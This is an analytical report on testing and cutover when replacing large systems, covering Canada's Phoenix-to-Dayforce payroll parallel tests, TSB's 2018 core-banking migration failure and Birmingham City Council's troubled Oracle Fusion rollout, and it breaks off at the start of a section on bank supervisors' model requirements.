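Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a set of briefing notes for a parliamentary hearing, puts Phoenix's pay accuracy at an average of 98.4% at the end of 2025. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reports that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay (extra pay for temporarily filling a more senior post) in the financial year 2024–25. These figures may be compatible, because the first is a fortnightly average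 and the second covers a whole year. If 1.6% of payments were wrong each fortnight and the errors fell on employees at random, about a third of employees would have at least one wrong payment over 26 fortnights. This is only a possible explanation, because the department's notes do not define the 98.4% figure.

The causes of these errors matter more for a parallel test than their number. Of the errors the auditors examined, roughly two-thirds came from data entry and one-third from delays in processing changes. If a clerk enters an employee at the wrong step of the salary scale, Phoenix calculates correctly from that record but produces the wrong pay. If the team copies the record accurately into Dayforce, Dayforce produces the same wrong pay, and the line counts as a match.

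The result for a late change depends on which records the team uses. Suppose a promotion took effect in March but the Pay Centre processed it in May. If the team tests the March payroll with the records as they stood in March, both systems pay the old salary. If it uses current records, Dayforce pays the new salary and the lines differ because Phoenix underpaid the employee in March. The team therefore has to decide whether to compare Dayforce with what Phoenix originally paid or with what it eventually paid after corrections.

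The backlog complicates this choice because some corrections have not happened yet. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada counted over 233,000 transactions in the Pay Centre's backlog at the end of September 2025, affecting more than 133,000 employees. For those people, both the original payment and the current record may be wrong. The Pay Centre, which now uses some AI and automation on its cases, is clearing the backlog first for the departments that will move to Dayforce first. The aim is to keep old errors out of Dayforce, but clearing the cases also makes Phoenix a better reference for testing those departments' pay.

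Shared Services Canada tried to reduce its dependence on Phoenix by comparing Dayforce with three different sources.

| Compared with | Size of the check | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government's own pay requirements, through test cases | 117 cases from all the pilot departments, covering earnings before deductions | 95% passed | Covers only requirements that Dayforce could already handle |
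| Phoenix | 58,098 lines for 2,371 employees | 52% within C$1, the rest expected or explained | Shares errors in copied records |
| Online calculators from the federal and Quebec tax authorities | 95 Canadian Heritage accounts, comparing net pay | 87% passed | Small, and does not check whether the salary or hours are right |

The checks complement one another. The test cases start from the pay rules, so they can reveal that Dayforce has a rule wrong even if Phoenix does too. The tax calculators, which are independent of both systems, showed that Dayforce was wrong on about 12 accounts, all because Ceridian had not yet entered recent changes to provincial tax rules. Only Phoenix provides thousands of real combinations of hours, allowances and deductions, including some that nobody would think to put in a test case.

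However, Shared Services Canada goes too far in claiming that the three comparisons removed the risk of relying on a single source. Only the comparison with Phoenix covered large numbers of real employees from gross pay to net. The test cases left out the 90 of the 582 requirements that Dayforce did not meet, which included some of the most complex. None of the three comparisons would find the employee on the wrong salary step. To find that error, somebody has to check the copied records for a sample of employees against the original documents, such as the letter of offer and the collective agreement. The sample should include employees whose pay matches perfectly, because a test team normally has no reason to look at them.

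### Feasibility and the new parallel cycles

After the trial, the Government of Canada spent a year assessing whether it could introduce Dayforce across the public service. Its *Human Capital Management Feasibility Report*, published in June 2025, gave the project 84.6% for the quality of its results, a weighted average of five criteria. The report recommended two more years of investment but warned that success was not certain. The government says it based the marks for quality on professional judgement, benchmarks and past lessons, so the score does not measure pay accuracy.

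The weakest result, which the average obscures, was the government's own ability to run the system and manage its data. It scored 74.9%, which counted as "insufficient", while Dayforce's ability to meet the government's requirements scored 90.7%. Each carried a third of the weight. PIPSC's *Government moves forward with Dayforce*, a statement from a union of public service professionals, rightly called the government's score the most alarming finding. Good software can't make up for an employer's inability to operate its payroll. An internal review, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Final advisory report*, found the assessment a valuable foundation for planning but noted that limitations had prevented a full check of every condition and critical threshold.

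Parallel testing resumed in November 2025. It covers the pay of employees at the organisations that will move first, which are Public Services and Procurement Canada, Shared Services Canada and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. Together they have about 30,000 employees. According to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025), a quarterly progress report, the first cycle began on 21 November. The team aimed to establish the testing process, confirm that the data was ready, and compare gross and net pay for the same people and periods. A second cycle, from 20 April to 30 June 2026, was to be more complex because it would include more employees.

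The data was better than in the earlier work. The team had loaded 96% of the records for Public Services and Procurement Canada and 98% of those for Shared Services Canada, whereas its migration tests a year before had used mock data. But the software was unfinished, and the Government of Canada put the build at 51% complete on 31 December 2025, almost six weeks after the cycle began. A test at that stage is useful for finding conversion errors early, but its results are weak evidence about the finished product. A low match rate would therefore not have been a reason to abandon the project, and the team will need to repeat these comparisons on the completed system.

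The government promised to report the results of the first cycle by 31 March 2026. As of early October 2026, neither that report nor any figures from the second cycle appear to be public. The progress report says parallel testing helped confirm that Dayforce calculates pay correctly, but it gives no match rate, number of employees or list of causes. Without those, an outsider cannot tell whether the project has improved on the 52% from the Canadian Heritage test.

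Alex Benay, the associate deputy minister in charge, extended the promise of publication at a staff briefing in March 2026. He said that the project would set its performance measures before the main testing began and publish the accuracy of every test pay run, according to the transcript in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2026). Queensland's board had relaxed its definitions of a serious defect during testing, and a published threshold would make it harder to do that unnoticed.

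The briefing also covered who can stop a launch. Kim Steele, who leads the technical work, described a system of two keys. A department must declare that it has taken part in testing, accepts the results and has trained its staff, and the project must confirm that the system works. In 2016, the heads of departments could not formally challenge the launch of Phoenix. Steele said she would not go ahead without accurate payroll results, tests of every component and a working function for mass back pay, among other conditions. She acknowledged that the project had not yet settled all its criteria, and she gave no figure for how accurate the results must be.

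That figure will be hard to choose, because even if Dayforce matched Phoenix perfectly, it would repeat Phoenix's mistakes. Benay put Phoenix's accuracy in the latest pay run at 98.8%. If that means 1.2% of payments were wrong, about 3,000 of the Pay Centre's 250,000 employees would still receive the wrong pay each fortnight. A better measure would count matching lines as correct only after checking a sample of them against the pay rules, and would count a difference in Dayforce's favour where Phoenix was at fault.

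### Launch dates and the cost of two systems

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission is due to switch to Dayforce in July 2027, and the other two organisations in December 2027. These dates are slightly earlier than the early 2028 date the government gave in June 2025. The project had aimed to finish configuring Dayforce by June 2026, but Public Services and Procurement Canada was still completing the design and build in August.

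Five months of live pay at the Commission will provide better evidence than any rerun, but only for a limited range of situations. The Commission has no backlog and does not use the Pay Centre, so a good start there will show that Dayforce can pay people, but not whether the Pay Centre's staff can use it to handle a large volume of work. If the other two organisations move in December, they will do so before the Commission has issued its first annual tax slips from the new system.

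In its March 2026 audit, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada concluded that the two lead departments were managing the project in a way that could deliver accurate pay and value for money. The auditors did not examine the system's testing or development, so their conclusion is not evidence that Dayforce calculates pay correctly. They also commented on the department's January 2026 decision, made after the audit period, to bring forward its target for moving all 100 or so departments and agencies to Dayforce from 2034 to 31 March 2031. The department did this partly to limit the cost and complexity of operating two pay systems.

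During the rollout, Phoenix will pay the departments that have not moved and Dayforce will pay the rest, whereas in a parallel run both systems calculate the same person's pay. The government must maintain both systems, connect both to its pension and finance systems, and have staff who know each of them. Employees will also transfer between departments on different systems, and Benay described managing those transfers as one of the big problems of the next five years. He said that avoiding this problem was a major reason his predecessors had moved everyone to Phoenix at once.

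The government spent C$785.6 million on running its existing pay operations in the financial year 2025–26, according to its own progress report. Much of this pays for advisors and call centres that it will need under either system. The C$252.5 million for pay software and IT support is a closer guide to the cost of keeping Phoenix running. Three years of that spending would come to about C$750 million, but avoiding it could save a good deal less, since some of the money pays for work that Dayforce will also need.

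The shorter schedule also leaves more time for delays before the supplier's support for Phoenix ends, which could be as early as 2036. Finishing the rollout in 2031 instead of 2034 would leave about five years rather than two, making it less likely that Canada will have to run an unsupported payroll, as Queensland did.

The auditors' concern was that the department would gain this time by giving up time for testing. They identified three risks:

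- It may have less time to test and stabilise Dayforce as departments join, and so less opportunity to correct faults.
- It may not clear the backlog before departments move, and could carry existing pay errors into Dayforce.
- Departments may have less time to prepare their data, adopt the new processes and train their staff.

After December 2027, about 97 organisations will have to move in 39 months, or roughly 30 a year. If a wave goes badly, the project will have little time to find the cause before the next one is due, unless it delays the end date. Benay told staff that the project would not move a department that was not ready, but that promise will be harder to keep under the 2031 target than it would have been under the old one.

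Phoenix will also serve as the fallback, and Benay said that the government could return to it if Dayforce failed catastrophically. This is an important improvement on 2016. But a department that has moved to Dayforce is protected only if staff keep its Phoenix records up to date, and the progress report promises only that the government will keep data in Phoenix until the rollout is complete. Shared Services Canada had advised setting a date to retire the old systems only after Dayforce had proved itself in live use. The government has now set the year in which the last department should leave Phoenix, and it did so more than a year before the first is due to leave.

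## Moving a bank's accounts: TSB in 2018

A payroll team can calculate March's pay twice and discard one result, but a bank cannot easily do the same with its core-banking system, the ledger that holds customers' balances and posts payments to them. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers from one core-banking system to another, almost entirely over a single weekend. The balances arrived intact, but up to 1.9 million people could not bank online, some for several weeks, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*.

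### Why a ledger is hard to run twice

Payroll runs once a fortnight or once a month on a fixed set of records, but payments reach a bank throughout the day, and the effect of each one depends on those before it. Suppose a customer has £200 in her account when her wages of £1,500 arrive and her rent of £700 falls due in the same second. The old ledger posts the wages first and then pays the rent, which leaves £1,000. The new ledger processes the rent first, rejects it for lack of money, and then posts the wages, which leaves £1,700. The balances differ by £700 even though neither ledger has a fault.

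The bank can stop this drift by resetting the new ledger to the old balance after each mismatch. But then it never sees the consequences of the new ledger's own decisions, such as the fee and the complaint that follow a refused payment.

Each payment must also leave the bank only once, so the bank has to disconnect one ledger from the payment networks, and the comparison doesn't test those connections. The bank could instead post each transaction to two live ledgers and send the money from only one. But if one posting goes missing, the balances differ, and a customer who sees the wrong one might withdraw £300 she has already spent. The bank may never recover that cash, whereas an employer can correct a wrong payslip the next month.

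A ledger that runs in the background also has no users, so the bank can check whether it calculates the right balances but not whether the app will work when a million people open it at once.

### What banks do instead

Banks can replace the full parallel run with several smaller checks. One is a trial migration, in which the bank copies records out of the old system, converts them and loads them into the new one. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which regulates banks' financial soundness, fined TSB, and its *Final Notice* (2022) describes cycles of these trials, followed by dress rehearsals in which the team had to finish in the time it would have on the actual migration weekend.

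After each load, the bank counts the accounts and compares each balance with the one in the old ledger at the same cut-off. Comparing totals is not enough, because the total would be the same if two customers' balances were swapped. The bank also has to check overdraft limits, standing orders, and interest earned but not yet paid.

Next, the bank can move a small group of real accounts early, often those of its own staff, who then pay real bills through the new system while everyone else stays on the old one. The bank can then move the remaining customers in groups over weeks or months. Each customer's balance is held on only one ledger, so the two ledgers cannot show conflicting balances, and a fault in the new system affects only the customers who have moved. But the bank must maintain both systems, send every incoming payment to the right ledger, and handle transfers between customers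 on different ones. TSB used trial migrations and staff accounts but decided against moving everyone else in groups.

### Why TSB chose a single weekend

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds' systems under an agreement that could last until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and expected to save about £160 million a year by moving it to Proteo, the platform Sabadell already used in Spain. SABIS, Sabadell's IT subsidiary, would build and run a British version. That version eventually needed 221 applications, and only 69 of them already existed in Proteo.

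Sabadell had moved seven banks onto Proteo before, and its usual method was to transfer all the data in one weekend. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, TSB largely adopted this method for four reasons:

- Moving in stages between platforms that different companies ran would be difficult.
- It would cost more.
- TSB believed that Lloyds was resistant to it.
- Customers would be worse off, because they might no longer see all their products in one place.

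The last reason is the weakest. It applies if a bank moves accounts one product or one sort code (the number that identifies a branch) at a time. If TSB had moved all of a customer's accounts together, most customers would have kept a single view, although joint accounts would have needed special handling. Difficulty and cost are more convincing reasons, because Lloyds would have had to separate the data repeatedly and keep its own service running in between. The law firm Slaughter and May reviewed the migration for TSB's board, which published the report in 2019. Computer Weekly reports that the firm criticised the failure to put the alternatives to the board.

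TSB moved some functions early, including the mobile app, cash machines and mortgage applications. But it moved most of the customer data at once, and it had no fallback. Lloyds would disable its platform for TSB soon after the transfer, and on 10 April 2018 TSB's board agreed to give up its contractual right to a separate copy of the Lloyds system, which it could have kept open until March 2019.

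The schedule made thorough testing harder. TSB first aimed for November 2017, a date it later admitted was "based on very little information". When it missed that date, it publicly promised to move in the first quarter of 2018, though it had not finished the new plan. In September 2017 a consultancy had estimated that user testing would last until late February 2018 even with fewer test cases, or into May with all of them. TSB's plan assumed that nearly all of this testing would be finished by December. Testing ended in April, by which time TSB had postponed some functions until after the launch.

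To keep the April launch date, TSB also departed from three of its own principles, which were to reduce overlapping work, complete a clean trial migration before the dress rehearsals, and set aside a phase for repeating earlier tests on the changed software. On 8 April, two weeks before the launch, executives had the bank's risk oversight team end its reviews, partly to avoid new demands that nobody had time to meet.

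### What the staff accounts could show

The pilot began with a small "Friends & Family" group who followed a script. In the next stage, TSB Beta, staff used a wider range of products however they liked. TSB planned for up to 2,000 staff customers and later reported that more than 1,600 took part (TSB, 2019).

This was useful evidence about the new system's functions. A few hundred people using real money without a test script will soon find a payment that fails or a statement with a missing line. As with a sample of pays, a group this large will almost certainly include someone affected by any fault that occurs in one account in 100, provided that staff use their accounts much as other customers do.

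A pilot of this size provides almost no evidence about load, because load depends on how many people use the system at once. If 1% of TSB's roughly 5.2 million customers logged in during the same few minutes, that would be about 52,000 people, or 26 times the largest planned pilot. The pilot also produced few incidents, so TSB and SABIS had little practice handling several failures at the same time.

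The functions that TSB moved early provided more realistic traffic, but they were simpler and depended on fewer suppliers than the full bank. Several had outages, and SABIS was sometimes slow to recover. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that TSB treated these problems as expected in a service that would improve as it matured, when it should have questioned whether SABIS was ready.

### The test on one data centre

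The new platform ran in two data centres, which were meant to share the traffic. If one failed, the other could carry all of it. A load balancer sent each customer to one data centre, and the customer's whole session was supposed to stay there.

On 28 February 2018, TSB's testing committee confirmed a plan to simulate a heavy load on both centres together. SABIS then proposed testing only one centre, and TSB agreed without taking the decision back to the committee or recording it. The full test would have interrupted live services, including cash machines for three or four hours. According to the Slaughter and May review, quoted by Tech Monitor, the underlying problem was that TSB had no separate environment for these tests and had to protect the services already running on the live one. Moving functions early was meant to reduce the risk of the launch, but it got in the way of testing the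 whole system.

TSB reasoned that if one centre could handle the load, two would do so easily. But using both also depended on the load balancer's rules for dividing traffic between them, and those rules were wrong. A customer could log in at one centre and have the next request go to the other, which had no record of the login, so the app displayed a message that the session had expired. Engineers had also misconfigured the software that checks logins, which made the problem worse. Running traffic through a single centre could not have revealed the routing fault, however heavy the load.

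The two regulators differ slightly on what the full test would have found. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, concludes in its *Final Notice* (2022) that the test would probably have revealed the fault. The Prudential Regulation Authority is more cautious and calls the omission a lost opportunity to find some of the problems. The Financial Conduct Authority's view is more persuasive for the session fault, which arose in exactly the arrangement that TSB left out, than for the capacity and coding problems that also appeared after the launch.

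The people who approved the launch had little chance of noticing the gap in the testing. The 65-page test report, finished on the afternoon before the board met, mentioned that the tests had used one data centre but presented this as a reason to expect even better performance in live use. The two-page summary that executives relied on did not warn of any risk.

### How the supplier vouched for its readiness

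TSB had no contracts with the 85 other suppliers SABIS relied on, so it asked SABIS for reassurance that the platform would meet the agreed service levels. SABIS replied by letter on 5 April 2018 that three of its four critical suppliers were "confident that their infrastructure is fit for purpose". Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS felt "comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern".

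SABIS had asked the suppliers for these confirmations only the day before. All but one, including the fourth, which arrived on 10 April, listed tasks or tests still to do. The Financial Conduct Authority found that they were partly statements of intention or expectation, not records of finished work. TSB did not check whether SABIS had questioned them and did not ask for an updated letter before the launch.

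The letter was not in the board's papers. Instead, TSB's own IT department gave the board one paragraph, dated 17 April, saying that SABIS had confirmed it "will have performed its obligations" and that the department was satisfied it could rely on this. The paragraph left out the suppliers' unfinished work and covered what SABIS would do, when the board needed to know what had already been done. A more useful confirmation would have listed each test, its date, the equipment and load used, the result, and anything still unresolved, so that a director who read "one data centre" could at least have asked why.

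Common ownership probably contributed to the weak checking. According to Computer Weekly's *TSB neglected to assess capabilities of main IT provider*, the review found that TSB did not assess SABIS as it would have assessed an outside company, because both belonged to Sabadell. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. According to the law firm Freshfields, his failings included poor oversight of suppliers and not considering whether to investigate further before he reassured the board.

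In the board's defence, TSB points to nine successful dress rehearsals and early moves, written assurances from executives and suppliers, and outside advice. The main memo recommending the launch ran to 972 pages. But QA Financial, citing the review, reports that the system went live with more than 2,000 testing defects and that the board had heard of only about 800. Like the boards and executives who approved the payroll launches in Queensland and Canada, TSB's directors decided on evidence that the people running the project had selected.

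### Seven months of disruption

TSB was due to reopen its services at 6pm on Sunday 22 April (Which?, *TSB to pay out £115.8m to customers hit by IT crisis*, 2018). Many customers who could not get into the app or website phoned the bank, but the phone service also had faults and too few staff for so many calls. People then went to the branches, where the computers were slow. The problems affected all 550 branches. Some online faults improved greatly within three days, but TSB did not return to normal operations until 10 December, more than seven months later.

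| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Customers unable to bank online | Up to 1.9 million |
| Complaints by 7 April 2019 | 225,492, or about 4.3% of customers |
| Redress paid by 7 April 2019 | £32.7 million |
| Total cost to TSB | About £366 million |
| Fines after a 30% discount | £29.75 million and £18.9 million |

The cost figure comes from Finextra's *TSB fined £48.6 million over operational resilience failures* and exceeds two years of the savings that Sabadell had expected. City A.M.'s *TSB Bank facing heavy criticism after investigation into IT meltdown* gives a slightly lower figure from TSB's accounts, more than £350 million, which includes the law firm's review and much of the compensation. According to the Bank of England, the combined fines would have been £69.5 million without the discount for settling.

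### Correct balances and a failed service

TSB says it transferred every customer account "to the penny", and the Prudential Regulation Authority agrees that the data migration succeeded, so the trial migrations and reconciliations seem to have worked. They checked whether the new ledger held the right records, and a parallel run of the two ledgers would mainly have checked the same thing. Such a run could have continued for months without revealing the login fault, because the fault was in the systems connecting customers to the ledger.

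Customers may also see the wrong information even when the bank's records are correct. Computer Weekly reports that some customers saw money disappear from their accounts and others could see accounts belonging to someone else. If the fault lay in how the system displayed accounts, reconciling the stored balances would not reveal it. To find it, testers have to log in to many customers' accounts at the same time and check that each login shows the right account.

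TSB called in IBM after the launch, and IBM concluded that the performance tests had not produced the necessary evidence of capacity. Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration* reports TSB's objection that IBM had written this after only three days and that its hypotheses were not final. The later investigations supported IBM's main conclusion, although evidence was missing about the link between the data centres as well as their capacity.

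Even a realistic load test might have underestimated demand, because the failure itself created extra traffic as worried customers logged in repeatedly and then telephoned. A bank can test for this by simulating an outage and sending several times the usual number of calls to its phone lines, but only if it anticipates an outage. TSB's practice exercises assumed that staff would resolve incidents within a few days.

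### Launching in groups

Moving customers in groups would have helped TSB mainly by limiting the size of the failure. If it had moved 50,000 customers first, about 1% of the total, the login fault might still have gone unnoticed, as it did in the staff pilot. But if the fault had appeared, at most 50,000 customers would have needed help by phone, and TSB could have delayed the next group while it corrected the routing. TSB would have had to keep paying Lloyds for longer and agree with Lloyds on how to run the two systems together. Those talks would have had to begin long before April 2018, while TSB could still choose when to leave.

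## Replacing finance software: Birmingham City Council and Oracle

TSB's new ledger had to do the same job as its old one, but an organisation that replaces its finance software usually changes the job as well, because the new package has its own sequence of orders, approvals and payments. In April 2022 Birmingham City Council, the local authority for England's second-largest city, moved its accounts from SAP software to Oracle's Fusion package. It then went for years without reliable accounts.

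### One package for the whole organisation

An *enterprise resource planning* (ERP) system is a single software package for accounts, purchasing, staff records and stock. Its parts share a database, so when a warehouse worker records a delivery, the system increases both the stock figure and the amount owed to the supplier. Few organisations use such a package exactly as sold. *Enterprise resource planning survey of Swedish manufacturing firms* (Olhager and Selldin, 2003) found that 92% of the firms surveyed had customised theirs to some extent.

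### Why staff would have to do everything twice

A payroll team can run a new system in parallel by copying in a fortnight's records and calculating the pay again. Records in an ERP system are created as people work, so a full parallel run requires those people to do the work in both systems.

Suppose a council pays £12,000 to repair a care home's boiler. Under the old process, the manager phones a plumber, who finishes on 28 March, and a finance clerk enters the invoice when it arrives on 6 April. Under the new process, the manager enters a request, a budget holder approves it, the system issues an order, the manager confirms the work is finished, and the clerk enters the invoice, which the system matches with the order. The new system then holds five records of the purchase, but only the invoice has a matching record in the old system.

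The monthly reports also differ. The new system counts the £12,000 in March, when the plumber finished, and the old one counts it in April, as each was designed to do. The systems agree only on the end results: £12,000 left the bank, the council owes the plumber nothing, and the annual accounts show the cost in the year that ended on 31 March, provided that an accountant makes the usual year-end adjustment in the old system.

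Parallel running adds work for managers as well as finance clerks. If the council receives 1,000 invoices a week and each takes five minutes to enter, entering them a second time takes 83 hours, more than two clerks' full-time work. Every manager who buys anything must also enter requests and confirmations in the new system, where they have no effect. Many would fill them in late or copy them from the old system, so the project team would learn little about whether the new process works.

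A project can avoid this by converting old transactions and loading them straight into the new ledger. That tests whether the new account codes and reports are right, but bypasses the requests, approvals and matching, which are the parts that have changed.

### How organisations make the change

Academic surveys contain little information about parallel runs of ERP systems. In November 2000 Olhager and Selldin sent a questionnaire to members of a Swedish production-planning society at 511 manufacturers. They received 190 usable replies, 158 of them from firms that had installed or were installing an ERP system. In their results, "big bang" means deploying the system throughout the organisation at once.

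| Way of introducing the system | Mean duration (months) | Standard deviation (months) | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once ("big bang") | 14.4 | 8.0 | 42% |
| "Mini big bang" | 15.5 | 10.7 | 20% |
| One module after another | 20.0 | 15.9 | 17% |
| One site after another | 23.0 | 13.0 | 20% |

The list has no category for parallel running, so it doesn't show how often firms used it. A firm that switched every site at once could have run both systems together for a month first.

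The big-bang projects were shorter, but this is weak evidence in their favour. Small and medium manufacturers in the United States tended to switch everything at once, while large ones tended to proceed in phases, and smaller firms have less to install. Durations also varied widely within each group. Among firms that went module by module, the standard deviation, which measures spread around the average, was nearly as large as the average.

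Mabert et al. (2003), in *Enterprise resource planning*, used better measures of success. They interviewed managers and users at 12 manufacturers, then built statistical models of which firms finished on time and within budget. But a project can meet both targets and still produce wrong accounts. These studies also predate cloud packages such as Fusion, so they are a poor guide to what a large public body should do now.

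### What Birmingham tested before the launch

In its 2019 business case, the council set a budget of £19.965 million and expected £27 million in savings. Insight Direct (UK) won the contract to install Oracle Fusion, working with a specialist firm, Evosys. The system launched a year late.

The fullest public account of what went wrong is by Grant Thornton, the council's auditor. It issued a public interest report, a formal step under local audit law, on 20 February 2025 (Birmingham City Council, *Notice of Public Interest Report*, 2025). According to Computing's *Catastrophic Birmingham City Council Oracle Fusion deployment went live*, the auditor described weak testing and known risks that nobody had adequately reduced before the launch. The article mentions no comparison of Fusion's results with SAP's.

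The gaps in testing were probably more basic than a missing parallel run. Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026), a news site's summary of earlier coverage and council papers, reports that the auditor Mark Stocks told councillors four core parts of the system had gone untested: the general ledger, the bills the council pays, the money it is owed, and bank reconciliation. The project also froze Fusion's design only two weeks before launch. Finance departments work in monthly cycles, so staff could not have taken the final design through a single month-end, with or without SAP running alongside it.

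The steering committee approved the launch without assessing the test results or the financial impact. According to Computer Weekly, Stocks later told councillors that all the suppliers had supported the decision and that "the information was there to stop this".

### How bank reconciliation failed

Finance staff also use "reconciliation" for the ongoing, routine task of matching each line of a bank statement with an entry in the organisation's own books. When a resident pays a £150 instalment of council tax, the local tax on homes, the money appears on the statement with a reference number, which the software uses to credit the resident's tax account. If the match fails, the council has the £150 but its records still show the resident in debt. It might send a reminder to somebody who has paid, and it cannot tell which of its debtors really owe money.

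Birmingham had decided to use Fusion as sold and change its own processes to fit, but it customised several functions. Its custom-built bank reconciliation tool did not work. A council report of June 2023 said that staff had to allocate a significant number of transactions by hand, according to Computer Weekly's *How poor IT project management failed Birmingham Oracle implementation*. Novaknown puts the cost of manual corrections at £5.3 million and the value of wrongly allocated transactions at about £2 billion.

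The council could have found this fault without a parallel run with SAP, because the bank's statement independently records what went in and out. It could have loaded a past month's statements into the new tool, counted the lines the tool failed to match, and compared the rest with the accounts that SAP had credited. Nobody would have had to enter a transaction twice. But the test would have needed a finished tool, and the late design freeze suggests that the project may not have had one in time.

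Customising the software made it resemble the old process, which in principle makes old and new results easier to compare. Birmingham paid for the custom code but did not use it to compare them.

### SAP after the launch, and the missing accounts

Computer Weekly reported that the council knew before the launch that its external auditors would need data from SAP, the old system, which could mean keeping it for much longer. By July 2023 the council was running both systems to keep its reporting up to date, according to *The Story of Birmingham City Council’s “Disastrous” ERP Rollout* (Stephen, 2023). Some suppliers were being paid twice and others not at all.

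This began after cutover and was meant to fill gaps in reporting, so it was not a parallel run in the sense used for payroll. SAP was also not an easy fallback, because it would have lacked any transactions that staff entered only in Fusion.

An insider told Computer Weekly that by January 2023 the council could not produce an accurate account of its spending. In a briefing on the 2025–26 budget, Audit Reform Lab, a research group at the University of Sheffield, wrote that the council had been unable to prepare accurate accounts since the launch. The agenda in Birmingham City Council's *Audit Committee* (2025) shows that in November 2025 the auditors were still reporting to councillors on the accounts for 2022–23 and 2023–24. The accounts for 2024–25 came up for approval on 25 February 2026, almost four years after the launch, according to Birmingham City Council's *Audit Committee* (2026).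 Their inclusion on the agenda does not establish that the auditors were satisfied with the figures.

Headteachers also waited months to learn the size of their budgets, and some schools faced threats of bailiffs over unpaid bills, according to Schools Week's *Birmingham withdraws schools from £100m IT system*.

### The cost

Estimates of the cost differ widely because they count different things. Novaknown gives all the figures below.

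| Figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Business case, 2019 | £19.965 million | The original project, including schools |
| First revised budget | £40 million | The original project after the launch slipped |
| Second revised budget | £131 million | Both attempts, once the council had decided to start again |
| Forecast, January 2026 | £144.4 million | Both attempts, up to 2027–28 |
| Spending reported in November 2026 | £128.1 million | Both attempts so far |
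| Audit Reform Lab's estimate | £216.5 million | Project spending to April 2026, plus lost savings and weaker tax collection |

The spending of £128.1 million is 6.4 times the original budget, and that ratio understates the overrun because the rebuilt system no longer serves schools. The highest estimate is closer to what the failure cost the city, but it depends on how much tax the council would have collected with a working system, which nobody can observe.

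Brock (2026), in *Councillor slams ‘lack of respect’ over delay*, notes that equal pay problems, as well as Fusion, contributed to the council's 2023 financial crisis.

### What the auditor blamed besides testing

Most of Grant Thornton's criticisms concern how the council ran the project. As Computing reports them, the council had not properly designed the business case or oversight arrangements before work began, and it did not involve the system's users early enough. Turnover was high among senior and operational staff, and the council lacked people with experience of managing such a programme, so it depended on its suppliers.

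The auditor wrote that council officers and supplier staff faced potentially conflicting pressures to stay within budget, avoid further delay and protect reputations. These pressures gave the suppliers their own reasons to go ahead. Reports to senior people were optimistic, and the risks appeared only in the detail.

These findings weaken the case that a parallel run would have saved the project. As with Phoenix, more evidence might not have helped, because the committee did not assess the test results it already had. Comparing the system with bank records would at least have given the committee one simple figure, the value of the previous month's receipts that the system could not match.

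There is less public evidence about the suppliers. Grant Thornton assessed them in a separate report, which the council can withhold because it bears on possible legal action. Novaknown, citing the *Birmingham Mail*, reports that the council signed completion certificates for Insight and Evosys in October 2022 despite a large volume of issues, and that Evosys presented the certificates when the council later challenged its work. A contract that required a completed bank reconciliation before the certificates were signed would have put the council in a much stronger position.

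Grant Thornton's role is in dispute. *Value for money and accountability* (Brackley and Leaver, 2024), a report by two Sheffield academics, examined the bankruptcy. Grant Thornton (2024) replied that the report contained significantly inaccurate and misleading information about its work as the council's auditor, and that its duty of confidentiality prevented it from giving the full facts.

### Rebuilding the system

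The council decided to install Fusion again. More than 100 full-time employees worked on the programme, and agency staff covered some of their usual jobs, according to Computer Weekly's *Birmingham Oracle project*. This gives an indication of how many people a replacement takes, not counting the extra work of entering transactions in both the old and new systems during a parallel run.

At the end of January 2026, Thomas Foster of Grant Thornton told councillors that the project had not properly established how to check whether its data was ready to move, particularly in finance. The launch was then due in July and might slip to September. Foster supported delay because he thought lowering standards to meet a deadline was a greater risk than the money and reputation the council might lose through further slippage.

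Neither the risks Foster listed nor the programme director's answers, as Computer Weekly reports them, included a period of running the old and new installations together. A full parallel run would have had a weakness, because it would have compared the new installation with the faulty 2022 one. Payroll is easier to compare, and some councils appear to treat it separately. The team on another council's Oracle project, which Grant Thornton reviewed, had divided its data migration into seven stages, including one labelled "PPR", which probably stands for parallel payroll run.

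The rebuilt system went live in August 2026. After about three months of use, the programme director reported no "showstopper" faults in papers for the audit committee, according to Novaknown. This is the project's own assessment, and the balances could still be wrong even if no fault was serious enough to stop work. The council will not close its first full set of annual accounts on the new system until after 31 March 2027.

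### Comparing end results

When a new system changes the process as well as the calculation, comparing the two systems step by step produces meaningless differences. The organisation has to compare the results that should be the same under either process. It can check many of these against evidence outside both systems.

| End result | Compare with | What a match would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
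| Cash | The bank's statements | Whether each receipt reached the right person's account |
| Debts to suppliers | Suppliers' own statements | Whether anybody approved the purchases |
| Opening balances at cutover | The old system's closing balances | Whether the new system handles later transactions correctly |
| Annual accounts | Audited accounts for a past year, rerun in the new system | Whether staff can produce them from live work |

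These comparisons need far less duplicate work than a full parallel run, but finding the cause of a difference takes longer. A wrong total for debts to suppliers might come from the invoices, the payments or the records moved from the old system, and staff have to work backwards through the transactions to find which. The classes of difference used in the Dayforce test still help, particularly "expected", because many timing differences, such as the boiler repair, are predictable.

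Birmingham never made such a comparison, so the case cannot show how well one works. The council's fraud audit trails, which record who changed what, were also switched off for more than 18 months, a fault that no comparison of balances would have found. Even if every payment had been correct and every balance had matched the bank's, nobody could have checked who had altered a supplier's account number. Controls of this kind need a direct test, in which somebody makes a change and then checks that it was recorded.

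## What bank supervisors ask for before a new model is relied on

The people who launched Phoenix, Birmingham's Oracle system and TSB's new platform also decided whether those systems were ready. American regulators make that decision themselves when a large bank wants to use its own risk models to calculate how much capital it needs. The bank must first run the models beside the standard calculation for at least a year, to its regulator's satisfaction. Regulators have always been less strict about models for other purposes, such as approving loans, and in April 2026 they relaxed their expectations further.

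### Two ways to calculate a bank's capital

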